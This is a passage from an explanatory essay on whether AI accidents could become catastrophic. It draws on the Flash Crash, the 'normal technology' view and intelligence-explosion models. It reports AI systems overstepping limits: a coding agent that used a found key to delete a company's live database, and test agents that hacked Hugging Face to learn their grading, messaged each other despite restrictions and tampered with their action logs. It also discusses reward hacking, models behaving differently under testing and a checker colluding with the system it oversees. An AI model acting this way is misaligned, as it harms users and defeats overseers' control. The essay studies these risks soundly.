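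None of this required a malfunction. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that the high-frequency traders' holdings responded to price changes as they had on the previous three days. These traders and the other firms that usually bought and resold contracts during the day never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

The five-second pause stopped the fall. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, which gave buyers time to return. Prices rose even though the selling program kept running until 2:51.

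Other safeguards made the crash worse. Many trading firms had automatic pauses that shut down their systems when prices moved too far. Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, recounts in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010) that firms could not tell whether the prices were real or a data error, so many stayed out of the market. With so few buyers, some shares sold for a penny. Shares in Procter & Gamble, a large consumer goods company, were down 23% one minute and 36% the next. Berman was struck that buyers across the whole market did not offer $25 million for them at the smaller discount.

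Each firm had a good reason to pause, but together they took away the buyers that everyone needed. This only partly supports Perrow's warning about safeguards, because the exchange's pause worked well. It applied at the same moment to everyone who traded the contract, whereas the firms had stopped at different times and in different ways.

At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down 998.5 points. *The Flash Crash of 2010* (Berman, 2011) called this the index's largest one-day point decline. But the main indices ended the day only about 3% down. A brake covered the whole E-mini market, and people had time to check their data and return. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator also agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 prices. The crash didn't damage the companies' factories or products, so investors still had good reason to buy the shares.

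### How such an accident could become global

Suppose 100 banks each use an AI model that makes a serious error on one day in 100. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 banks have one on the same day is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. If every bank uses the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the chance is 1 in 100. A regulator who examined each bank separately would see the same error rate in both cases.

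Correlated failure also weakens safety checks. Suppose three AI checkers each miss 10% of faults. If they miss them independently, one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the checkers share a model that cannot detect 5% of faults, at least 50 in 1,000 get through, however many copies are used.

Dependence on the same equipment can have a similar effect. investingLive's *Ongoing issues have halted trade at the CME for an extended time* (2025) reported that a cooling problem at CyrusOne's data centres halted trading at the CME in November 2025. AI was not the cause, but the exchange that had stopped the fall in 2010 had itself become a single point of failure.

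People might also be unable to take over from automated systems. During the Flash Crash, some firms went back to trading by hand, but they could follow only some of the shares because trading volume had risen almost tenfold. Afterwards, the SEC took about three months to assemble the data on share trading. Those firms still had experienced traders, but after years of relying on AI, an organisation might have no staff left who knew how to do the work.

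These weaknesses could combine if, for example, a few models managed most electricity, payments and food deliveries. A faulty update might make the models misread an unusual shortage, leading agents in many countries to cut or hoard supplies. Other agents might treat the cuts as evidence of a worse shortage and do the same. Operators couldn't run the networks by hand, and switching off the agents would stop the remaining deliveries. If this lasted for weeks, it could do enormous harm even if no system sought power.

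Military systems could cause a catastrophe more directly. One system might mistake a harmless signal for an attack and retaliate automatically, and the other side's system might respond before anyone found the error. Nobody could undo a missile strike the way the exchanges cancelled trades.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative AI catastrophes. In Barrett and colleagues' summary, the decisive kind is a quick and open takeover. In the accumulative kind, threats and vulnerabilities caused by AI build up gradually until some trigger leads to a loss of control. The trigger might look minor, and removing it might only delay the catastrophe until another trigger occurs.

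### Why past accidents have stayed small

An obvious objection is that known accidents caused by complexity and tight coupling have been local and recoverable. The Flash Crash lasted less than half an hour, and Three Mile Island was much less serious than Chernobyl. Perrow also was not writing mainly about the end of civilisation. His definition of "catastrophic potential", quoted in an Ohio University *Book Review*, includes the ability to kill hundreds of people at once.

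People also learn from accidents. Within months of the Flash Crash, the SEC approved a trial of a common rule that paused trading in a share if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. The pauses soon took effect in about a dozen shares, which gave regulators a chance to study and improve them.

Those who worry about larger accidents can reply that the Flash Crash stayed small for reasons that might not hold elsewhere. There may be no emergency stop that covers every country's power grid or army, and some kinds of harm are irreversible. A good record in systems where people can still take over is weak evidence about systems where they can't.

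But this reply assumes that institutions will hand over critical work without safeguards or backups, even after smaller accidents have shown the danger. It also assumes that one fault would defeat many different local arrangements, and that the damage would last. The record therefore gives good reason to doubt that complexity and tight coupling are enough to cause a global catastrophe. It is much less reassuring about a world in which most essential services rely on the same few models and nobody has practised running them without AI.

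## The view that ordinary engineering and institutions can contain AI accidents

The catastrophes described so far all require AI systems to have a great deal of power, whether people hand it over or the systems seize it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people can prevent this without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Their definition of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades.

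On this view, accidents may be frequent, but most will be small. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, an AI coding agent there had trouble with its login details, found an access key for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file, and used the key to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. Such trouble seems common. Over half of UK firms say that an AI agent has "gone rogue" and affected their business or customers (Cawley, 2026, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*), though the phrase could cover anything from a wrong email to a lost database.

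### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but far more power because they have better knowledge and tools. A system could likewise be extremely good at many tasks and still have little power if people limited what it could reach.

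Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody could stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Many of the limits would lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

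Narayanan and Kapoor draw their methods largely from cybersecurity and safety engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. If PocketOS had kept the key out of its agent's reach, the agent could not have used it to delete the database. Developers can also make actions reversible, or stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, as the exchange's pause did in the Flash Crash. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because the person would approve everything without much thought, or a less careful competitor would win the business.

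One worry is that capable AI systems will find ways around their limits, as some did in 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, recount that hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions. These incidents are compatible with the claim that accidents stay bounded, since the harm was nowhere near catastrophic. But they count against the claim that control is not particularly hard, because a leading developer failed to confine its own agents during a test.

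### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be slowest to adopt AI where mistakes would do the most harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testing does not reveal. The health records company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis.

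Hospitals were using the sepsis tool before anyone caught the error, which is a reason for hospitals to be cautious but also evidence that caution can fail.

Adoption also takes time because people have to reorganise their work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

Critics answer that AI is spreading much faster. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that AI had been adopted faster than the personal computer, and that at least 700 million people used leading systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it is hard to tell from such figures how much people use AI, or what for. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. In a survey of American doctors the same year, about 12% said they asked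 a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, also finds the adoption of AI ordinary, "boring even".

The figures from 2024 are weak evidence about agents, which have improved a great deal since. In May 2026, in a newsletter also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues accepted "mounting evidence" that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no human help. The UK figure suggests that many firms have already given agents enough access to cause trouble, but it is not evidence that agents are running power stations. A slow start also may not last. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually, but only "at first".

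### Learning by trial and error

Slow adoption gives people time to learn from small failures. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. Self-driving cars have improved in roughly this way over more than two decades, with each version having to prove reliable before it was allowed to drive in harder conditions. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the normal technology view, mentions one of the trivial failures along the way, when driverless Waymo cars crowded into a parking lot at night and honked incessantly at one another.

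Air travel is probably the best example of what this process can achieve. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jan Reig Torra published estimates in 2024 of how many times passengers around the world boarded a commercial flight for each passenger who died:

| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
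| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39 in half a century. Narayanan and Kapoor count early aviation among the industries in which competition once led companies to neglect safety.

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, is an example of how engineers have learned from accidents. Two Comets broke up in the air within three months in 1954. Airlines grounded the planes, and investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly changed the pressure inside it, as flights would, until the metal cracked. Engineers used the findings in later aircraft. They could do this because each crash was local, so the industry survived and investigators had wreckage to examine, and because aircraft designs changed slowly enough for the lessons to stay useful.

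People have not always learned from the first failure. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, airlines kept flying the model until a second crash in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

There might be no second chance after an AI accident. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology because some failures may be irreversible, and adds that AI spreads much more easily. Experience alone also can't show that a very rare catastrophe is rare enough. If the chance of a global catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 every year, the chance of getting through n years without one would be 0.999ⁿ, which stays above 5% until n is almost 3,000. It would therefore take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to rule out a risk that large with the usual 95% confidence. By contrast, the world's airlines make 3,000 flights in about an hour, so experience alone can make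 flying safe.

Copies of an AI model may also fail together. All Comet airliners were prone to metal fatigue, but fatigue depends on how much an aircraft has flown, so they did not all fail at once, and the first crashes were a warning about the rest. A faulty update to an AI model could reach every user at once. Developers can reduce this danger by releasing updates to a few users first, but only if the fault appears quickly and in ordinary use.

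Unlike an aeroplane, an AI model may behave better when it is being inspected. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model's good record in minor tasks may be weaker evidence of what it will do in important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They expect developers to look for it before and after release.

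### Commercial incentives

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the field. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety results and lost its licence, which helped put it behind Waymo. Uber, whose fatal crash in Arizona followed from similar pressures, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was part of the reason some of these companies did better than others.

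Businesses that use AI agents seem to feel some of the same pressure. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports that firms are limiting how much agents can do on their own because they fear rogue agents. Customers may still struggle to tell which systems are reliable. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors have proposed measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

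But a handful of car companies is a small sample, and cars are a favourable case because everybody can see which company built the car that hit someone. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that social media worked out differently. Researchers still dispute how much harm its recommendation systems do, and neither the market nor regulators acted quickly. Competition also led to poor safety in meatpacking, mining and steamboats until regulation made companies bear the costs. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want safety rules wherever the market falls short.

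They admit a more serious exception. If a very large company caused an accident, its going out of business afterwards might be little consolation, because "it might take down civilization with it". They give the example of an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. A company can lose no more than it is worth, so the prospect of bankruptcy gives it no extra reason to prevent a disaster 1,000 times more costly than one that would already ruin it. Commercial incentives are therefore good evidence that companies will work to prevent ordinary accidents, but much weaker evidence that they will do enough to prevent global ones.

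### Human norms, and AI that checks AI

Some researchers place more trust in the models themselves. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control* that models trained on human writing can learn ordinary human values fairly easily and early on. Thorstad similarly expects that a capable system would see why disempowering humanity is wrong. If they are right, older thought experiments about machines that follow instructions too literally are a poor guide to systems trained on much of what people have written about right and wrong.

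Modern models understand instructions much better than those thought experiments suggest. But OpenAI's agents still broke into another company's computers to find out how a test would be marked, although human writing offers little support for doing so. Their training had evidently not made them follow the norm against such break-ins, whether or not they had learned it.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on a model's own values and more on outside checks, many of which could use AI. One language model can judge whether another's proposed action is safe, and a simple, reliable system can oversee a more capable but less reliable one. They also expect progress in AI to make deception easier to detect. Developers have an advantage in detecting it because they can examine a system's internals.

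These checks are useful, but they may not be independent. Checkers built on the same model may miss the same faults. The agents that communicated through the wiki also raise the possibility that a checker could cooperate with the system it was supposed to oversee. A much simpler checker would be less likely to do either, but it might not understand what a more capable system was doing.

### Resilience instead of preventing one catastrophe

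Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could help to establish whether it is. An asteroid called YR4 posed a similar kind of risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and the 2% reflected uncertainty about its path, which more measurements resolved. Narayanan and Kapoor put little trust in numerical estimates of AI risk, because there is no set of similar past events from which to calculate them.

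This is a good reason to do the research, but it makes sense to take the risk seriously in the meantime, as it did with the asteroid until astronomers had ruled out an impact.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to act now. They recommend concentrating on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, because it helps against many kinds of failure, including ones nobody predicted. Their proposals include early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for critical infrastructure.

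Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands. If most applications relied on a few approved models, a flaw in one could affect them all, much as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Using a greater variety of models is also their best answer to the worry that copies of one model could fail together. But this works only if important services use different models, and competition alone may not bring that about. They also acknowledge that releasing models openly would make the market more varied but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

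Some people who are much more pessimistic also favor resilience. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which considers scenarios in which people could never regain control, recommends monitoring the equipment used for bioengineering. This would make it harder for both AI systems and terrorists to use an engineered pathogen.

In their May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that slow adoption offers no protection against attackers, who do not have to wait for organisations to change how they work. They were writing about misuse, but the same is true of an AI system that escapes its developers' control. They also conceded that governments have invested far too little in resilience, which they attributed partly to a US federal government that is bad at the ordinary work of passing laws, funding programmes and coordinating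 agencies. Whether institutions can prepare in time is therefore a problem for their view as well as for more alarming ones.

The 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. This limit is sensible for an essay about economic change, but it leaves a large gap in any argument that AI accidents will stay local. Automated military systems could start a war by accident even if every hospital, bank and car company adopted AI very carefully.

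### What would count against this view

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly those working in teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI system that was clearly superhuman at persuasion would especially undermine their view, because it could talk people into giving it power.

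Rapid adoption in high-stakes work would also count against their view. In 2025 they had seen no examples of this, even where no regulation prevented it, and they called the speed of adoption a key measure to watch. They conceded that if adoption were fast enough, regulators might be unable to intervene in time. A rush by rival countries to use AI without adequate safeguards would be another bad sign.

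The 2025 guide says that a breakthrough by an AI model should not make anyone more sceptical of its view, just as a disappointing model should not make anyone more confident in it. This follows from the distinction between capability and power, but it also means that much of the most visible evidence about AI does not help show whether the view is right. Evidence about adoption may come later, when there is less time to respond.

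The possible exception is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. The guide says that the core of the view holds even then, but its authors concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, defended the framework "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, said they would test regularly for signs of it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written.

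## The view that rapid and unexpected capability gains would make accidents worse

Air travel became safe over several decades, as engineers investigated one crash after another. In the last part of his 2016 claim, Karnofsky says people might not have that much time with AI, because its capabilities could improve both rapidly and unexpectedly.

Progress can be rapid without surprising anyone. If a company doubled its model's capabilities every four months, as planned, testers might not finish with one model before another replaced it. Progress can also be slow but surprising. A company might leave a model unchanged for a year, until someone connected it to new software tools and found that it could do something nobody had tested.

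### Warning time

Warning time is the time between the first clear sign of a danger and the arrival of systems able to cause it at full scale. Suppose capability doubles every d months, and the full danger requires k times the capability of the system that gave the first sign. After n doublings, capability has grown by a factor of 2ⁿ. It therefore reaches k after log₂(k) doublings, and the warning time is:

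T = d × log₂(k)

If k is 32, the warning lasts five doublings. That is 35 months if each doubling takes 7 months, but only 18 months if each takes 3.6. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has reported doubling times close to both of these for AI time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

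| Growth from first sign to full danger (k) | Warning if d = 7 months | Warning if d = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 35 months | 18 months |
| 8 | 21 months | 10.8 months |
| 2 | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 1 | None | None |

Rapid capability gains make d smaller, and unexpected ones make k smaller. If the first system to show a dangerous ability already has enough of it to cause a catastrophe, k is 1 and there is no warning, even if progress has been slow.

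The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant and that one measure of capability tracks the danger. The second assumption is doubtful, because the danger also depends on what people let a system control. The formula also assumes that people recognise the first sign immediately. If they took six months, they would lose about a sixth of a 35-month warning but a third of an 18-month one. Nobody knows k in advance, so the formula is better for comparing rates of progress than for predicting a date.

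### Less time to learn and repair

Safeguards that work on today's systems may fail on stronger ones. In Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, says he expects better grading and fixes for reward hacking to help only for the next few generations of models. Those generations could span a decade if progress were slow, but perhaps only a year if a new model arrived every few months.

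In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord adds that bigger jumps between releases would take away the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Ord also expects faster AI research to speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as safety research and deliberation inside AI companies. This isn't certain, because AI can help with safety research too, but some protective work depends on people and factories, which AI can't speed up as much.

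People may also discover an ability only when a system uses it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives further details of the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents security tests to complete in isolation, but the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. An evaluation is a good time to discover such abilities, but these agents had already broken into another company before people discovered what they could do.

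Fast progress also means that a company falls further behind if it stops to investigate. If capability doubles every 7 months, a company that pauses for three months falls behind by a factor of about 1.3. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the factor is about 1.8. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that institutions racing to deploy powerful systems would take too few precautions, and a shorter doubling time gives them more reason to race. An investigation may also finish too late to be useful. *我们距离RSI还有多远?* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of a discussion among three AI researchers, reports that they expect companies to go from releasing a model every three months to releasing one every week, then every day and eventually every hour.

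### Sudden changes in behaviour

Gradual improvement in a system can suddenly change what it does. The best-known experiment on this is by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on four kinds of task, including traffic control and a simulated pandemic, with rewards that did not quite match the true goal. They varied the agents' capability, for example by using larger neural networks or training for longer.

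In one traffic task, an agent controlled a car joining a busy highway. The true goal was to shorten the average journey time, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks let the car join. Agents with larger networks stopped it on the ramp, because a joining car slows down the many cars already on the highway. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the stopped car never joined the highway. More capable agents often earned a higher reward while doing worse at the true goal, and in some cases true performance dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little reason to expect this.

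The experiment used small systems in simulations, so it shows that sudden failures are possible but not how common they are in modern models. Researchers have since described similar jumps in what language models can do. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, said in the discussion that, according to 张, a model's success rate on a single task may leap from 0.5% to 90% during reinforcement learning. These leaps come at different times for different tasks, so overall progress looks smooth when developers average dozens of tasks.

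Such a leap can come from gradual improvement. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to complete a task. If its success rate on each step is 59%, it completes the whole task only about 0.5% of the time. If the rate on each step gradually rises to 99%, it completes the task about 90% of the time. A developer who measured the individual steps could have seen the change coming. Such measurements might make surprises rarer, but only for abilities that somebody has thought to measure.

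### Where rapid gains could come from

One possible source of such gains is a breakthrough with very general uses, the kind Karnofsky had in mind. The development of GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, is a good example. O'Neill contrasts DeepMind's early attempt to achieve intelligence through games with OpenAI researcher Alec Radford's decision to train a model to predict the next piece of text. The same basic method later produced models that could translate, write software and answer medical questions, without anyone designing a separate system for each task.

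AI could also speed up its own development. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI did by itself, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% to 26%.

If AI could do all of this work, the number of researchers might grow enormously. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. Models used about 500,000 tokens in research tasks of up to eight hours, so 10 trillion would be enough for the daily work of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current models. But leading AI companies employ only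 thousands of researchers, so even 2 million would be a huge increase.

If AI takes over AI research, it could cause an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. Chan and colleagues think this could weaken human control and leave less time to adapt. People who no longer did the research might lose the expertise to notice problems, and a misaligned system could corrupt the development of its successors.

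### A simple model of the feedback

Whether AI research would keep accelerating depends on whether AI improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In the simplest model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Let E be the total research effort so far. Capability, meaning how much research the computers can do in a given time, is Eʳ, so each doubling of total effort multiplies capability by 2ʳ. Because AI does the research, new effort accumulates at a rate equal to capability:

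dE/dt = Eʳ

If r = 1, the solution is E = E₀eᵗ, where E₀ is the effort at the start. This is exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. For any other value of r, integrating gives:

E¹⁻ʳ = E₀¹⁻ʳ + (1 − r)t

If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. For example, when r = ½, capability rises in a straight line. If r is above 1, growth is faster than exponential, and E becomes infinite at a finite time. When r = 2, E = 1/(1/E₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/E₀. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects E to become infinite. The model would stop being accurate before then, but it could hold through a very large rise in capability.

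Comparing successive doublings of capability also shows why 1 is the threshold. Each doubling requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but research also goes twice as fast as it did one doubling earlier. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
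| 1.2 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.71 |

The model leaves out how long each round of the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Capability can't shoot up towards infinity unless this time shrinks towards zero. If every new system needed a three-month training run, only four rounds could happen in a year. That would rule out the most extreme growth, but each round might still increase capability by more than the last, leaving people few systems of intermediate strength to learn from.

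### Estimates of r

In this model, capability grows at r times the rate of total effort, so researchers can estimate r by dividing the first growth rate by the second. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI models on fixed tasks has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year, and research staff by about 2.4. Dividing the natural logarithms of these factors, 0.92 by 0.86, gives an r of 1.07.

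Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated in 2025 that r was between 1 and 4. Tadepalli compares this with several other estimates. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied computer chess, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) drew on computer vision, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covered several fields.

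| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Rates of software improvement | None given | 1–4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the computing needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

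Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below 1. The data are also poor. For example, Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, although much of the work at AI companies never appears in a paper.

Using Ho and Whitfill's results, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else slowed it. Each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. If the five doublings in the warning-time example shortened at that rate, with the first taking 3.6 months, the warning would last about 11 months instead of 18.

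The calculation implicitly makes the questionable assumption that twice as many researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Models of research usually assume that extra researchers duplicate some of one another's work. If twice as many researchers only doubled the pace, the same r would give a tenfold speed-up in about 23 months instead of 17. That is still fast, but the timing depends considerably on details that nobody has measured well.

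Davidson and Houlden guess that a software-driven explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

### What could limit the feedback

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and hiring more researchers doesn't provide more of it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour can substitute for computing power. Two versions of their model gave conflicting answers. Chan and colleagues explain that the answer depends largely on whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. If they must, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

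More efficient software would not necessarily solve this problem. Suppose a company can afford ten experiments, each a tenth the size of its main training run. An improvement that halves the cost of any given experiment also lets the company train a model that is effectively twice as large. If useful experiments must then be twice as large too, the company can still afford only ten.

Growing computing power may also have inflated the estimates of r. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new model design makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient but very large ones 4 times as efficient. If researchers discovered the design when training runs were small and measured its benefit after the runs had become 1,000 times larger, they would credit software with a gain that depended on more computing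 power. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, because AI companies seem to compare models made only a few months apart, and computing power grows much less in that time. Davidson, who co-wrote two of the estimates in the table, is guessing about how the companies measure progress and wants them to publish the data that would test this guess.

A related worry is that automated researchers with small experiment budgets might miss the most important ideas. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives the transformer, the design behind modern language models, as an example of a breakthrough whose benefits appear only at large scale.

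Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can learn mathematics and programming by generating their own attempts and checking whether they succeed, but in biology they may have to wait for laboratory experiments. An explosion might therefore produce systems that are superhuman at AI research well before they are superhuman at everything else.

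Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research could go only ten times faster. Tadepalli therefore argues that an explosion requires AI both to take over new tasks quickly and to become more efficient at those it already does. Efficiency alone may not be enough, since even a very large number of first-year computer science students would not do better AI research than Radford, and the same may be true of mediocre AI researchers. But without gains in efficiency, the same computers would have to spread their work across more and more tasks.

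Tadepalli found that both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew on the range of published evidence, but explicitly does not treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so it does not test the most important objection. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency is improving.

Fast enough automation might overcome some of these limits. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy that automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became explosive within six years, partly because higher output paid for more research. Bottlenecks did not change the result if automation advanced quickly enough. But Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*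 points out that some research must be done in sequence, so millions of extra researchers might not help as much as simple models predict.

The evidence from inside AI companies is mixed. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes the three months METR spent inside Anthropic. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that METR found the pace of capability progress there had doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, while staff informally said that AI tools had made researchers twelve times as productive. If both figures are roughly right, most of the extra productivity did not lead to faster progress, as one would expect if computers or data were limiting progress. The staff may also have overestimated how much the tools helped. METR noted that the public version of its report omits most of the evidence it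 found most informative.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. At an 80% success rate, one widely used method of extrapolation gives task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times longer than Google measured. This is a good reason to distrust dates based on benchmarks, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress, because a system that starts from a lower level can still improve quickly.

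Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that a software-driven explosion was unlikely in a November 2026 discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). Erdil said the feedback would have to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement while computing power and real-world data stayed roughly fixed, and did not think the evidence justified much confidence that it would. Erdil put the chance of such an explosion in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, whereas Kokotajlo thought AI research itself was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

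Erdil's timeline seems to have shortened considerably. In April 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu argued on Patel's podcast that artificial general intelligence was three decades away. The comparison is rough because general intelligence and full automation are not quite the same thing.

Even a sceptic's estimate of a 10–20% chance within three years is high enough to support Karnofsky's view that rapid gains deserve attention, though it gives no reason to treat an explosion as the default. The bottlenecks are much better arguments against rapid progress than against surprises. A shortage of computers could delay the next model by years, but people could still discover a dangerous ability in a model they were already using.

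## Why the risk is hard to summarise

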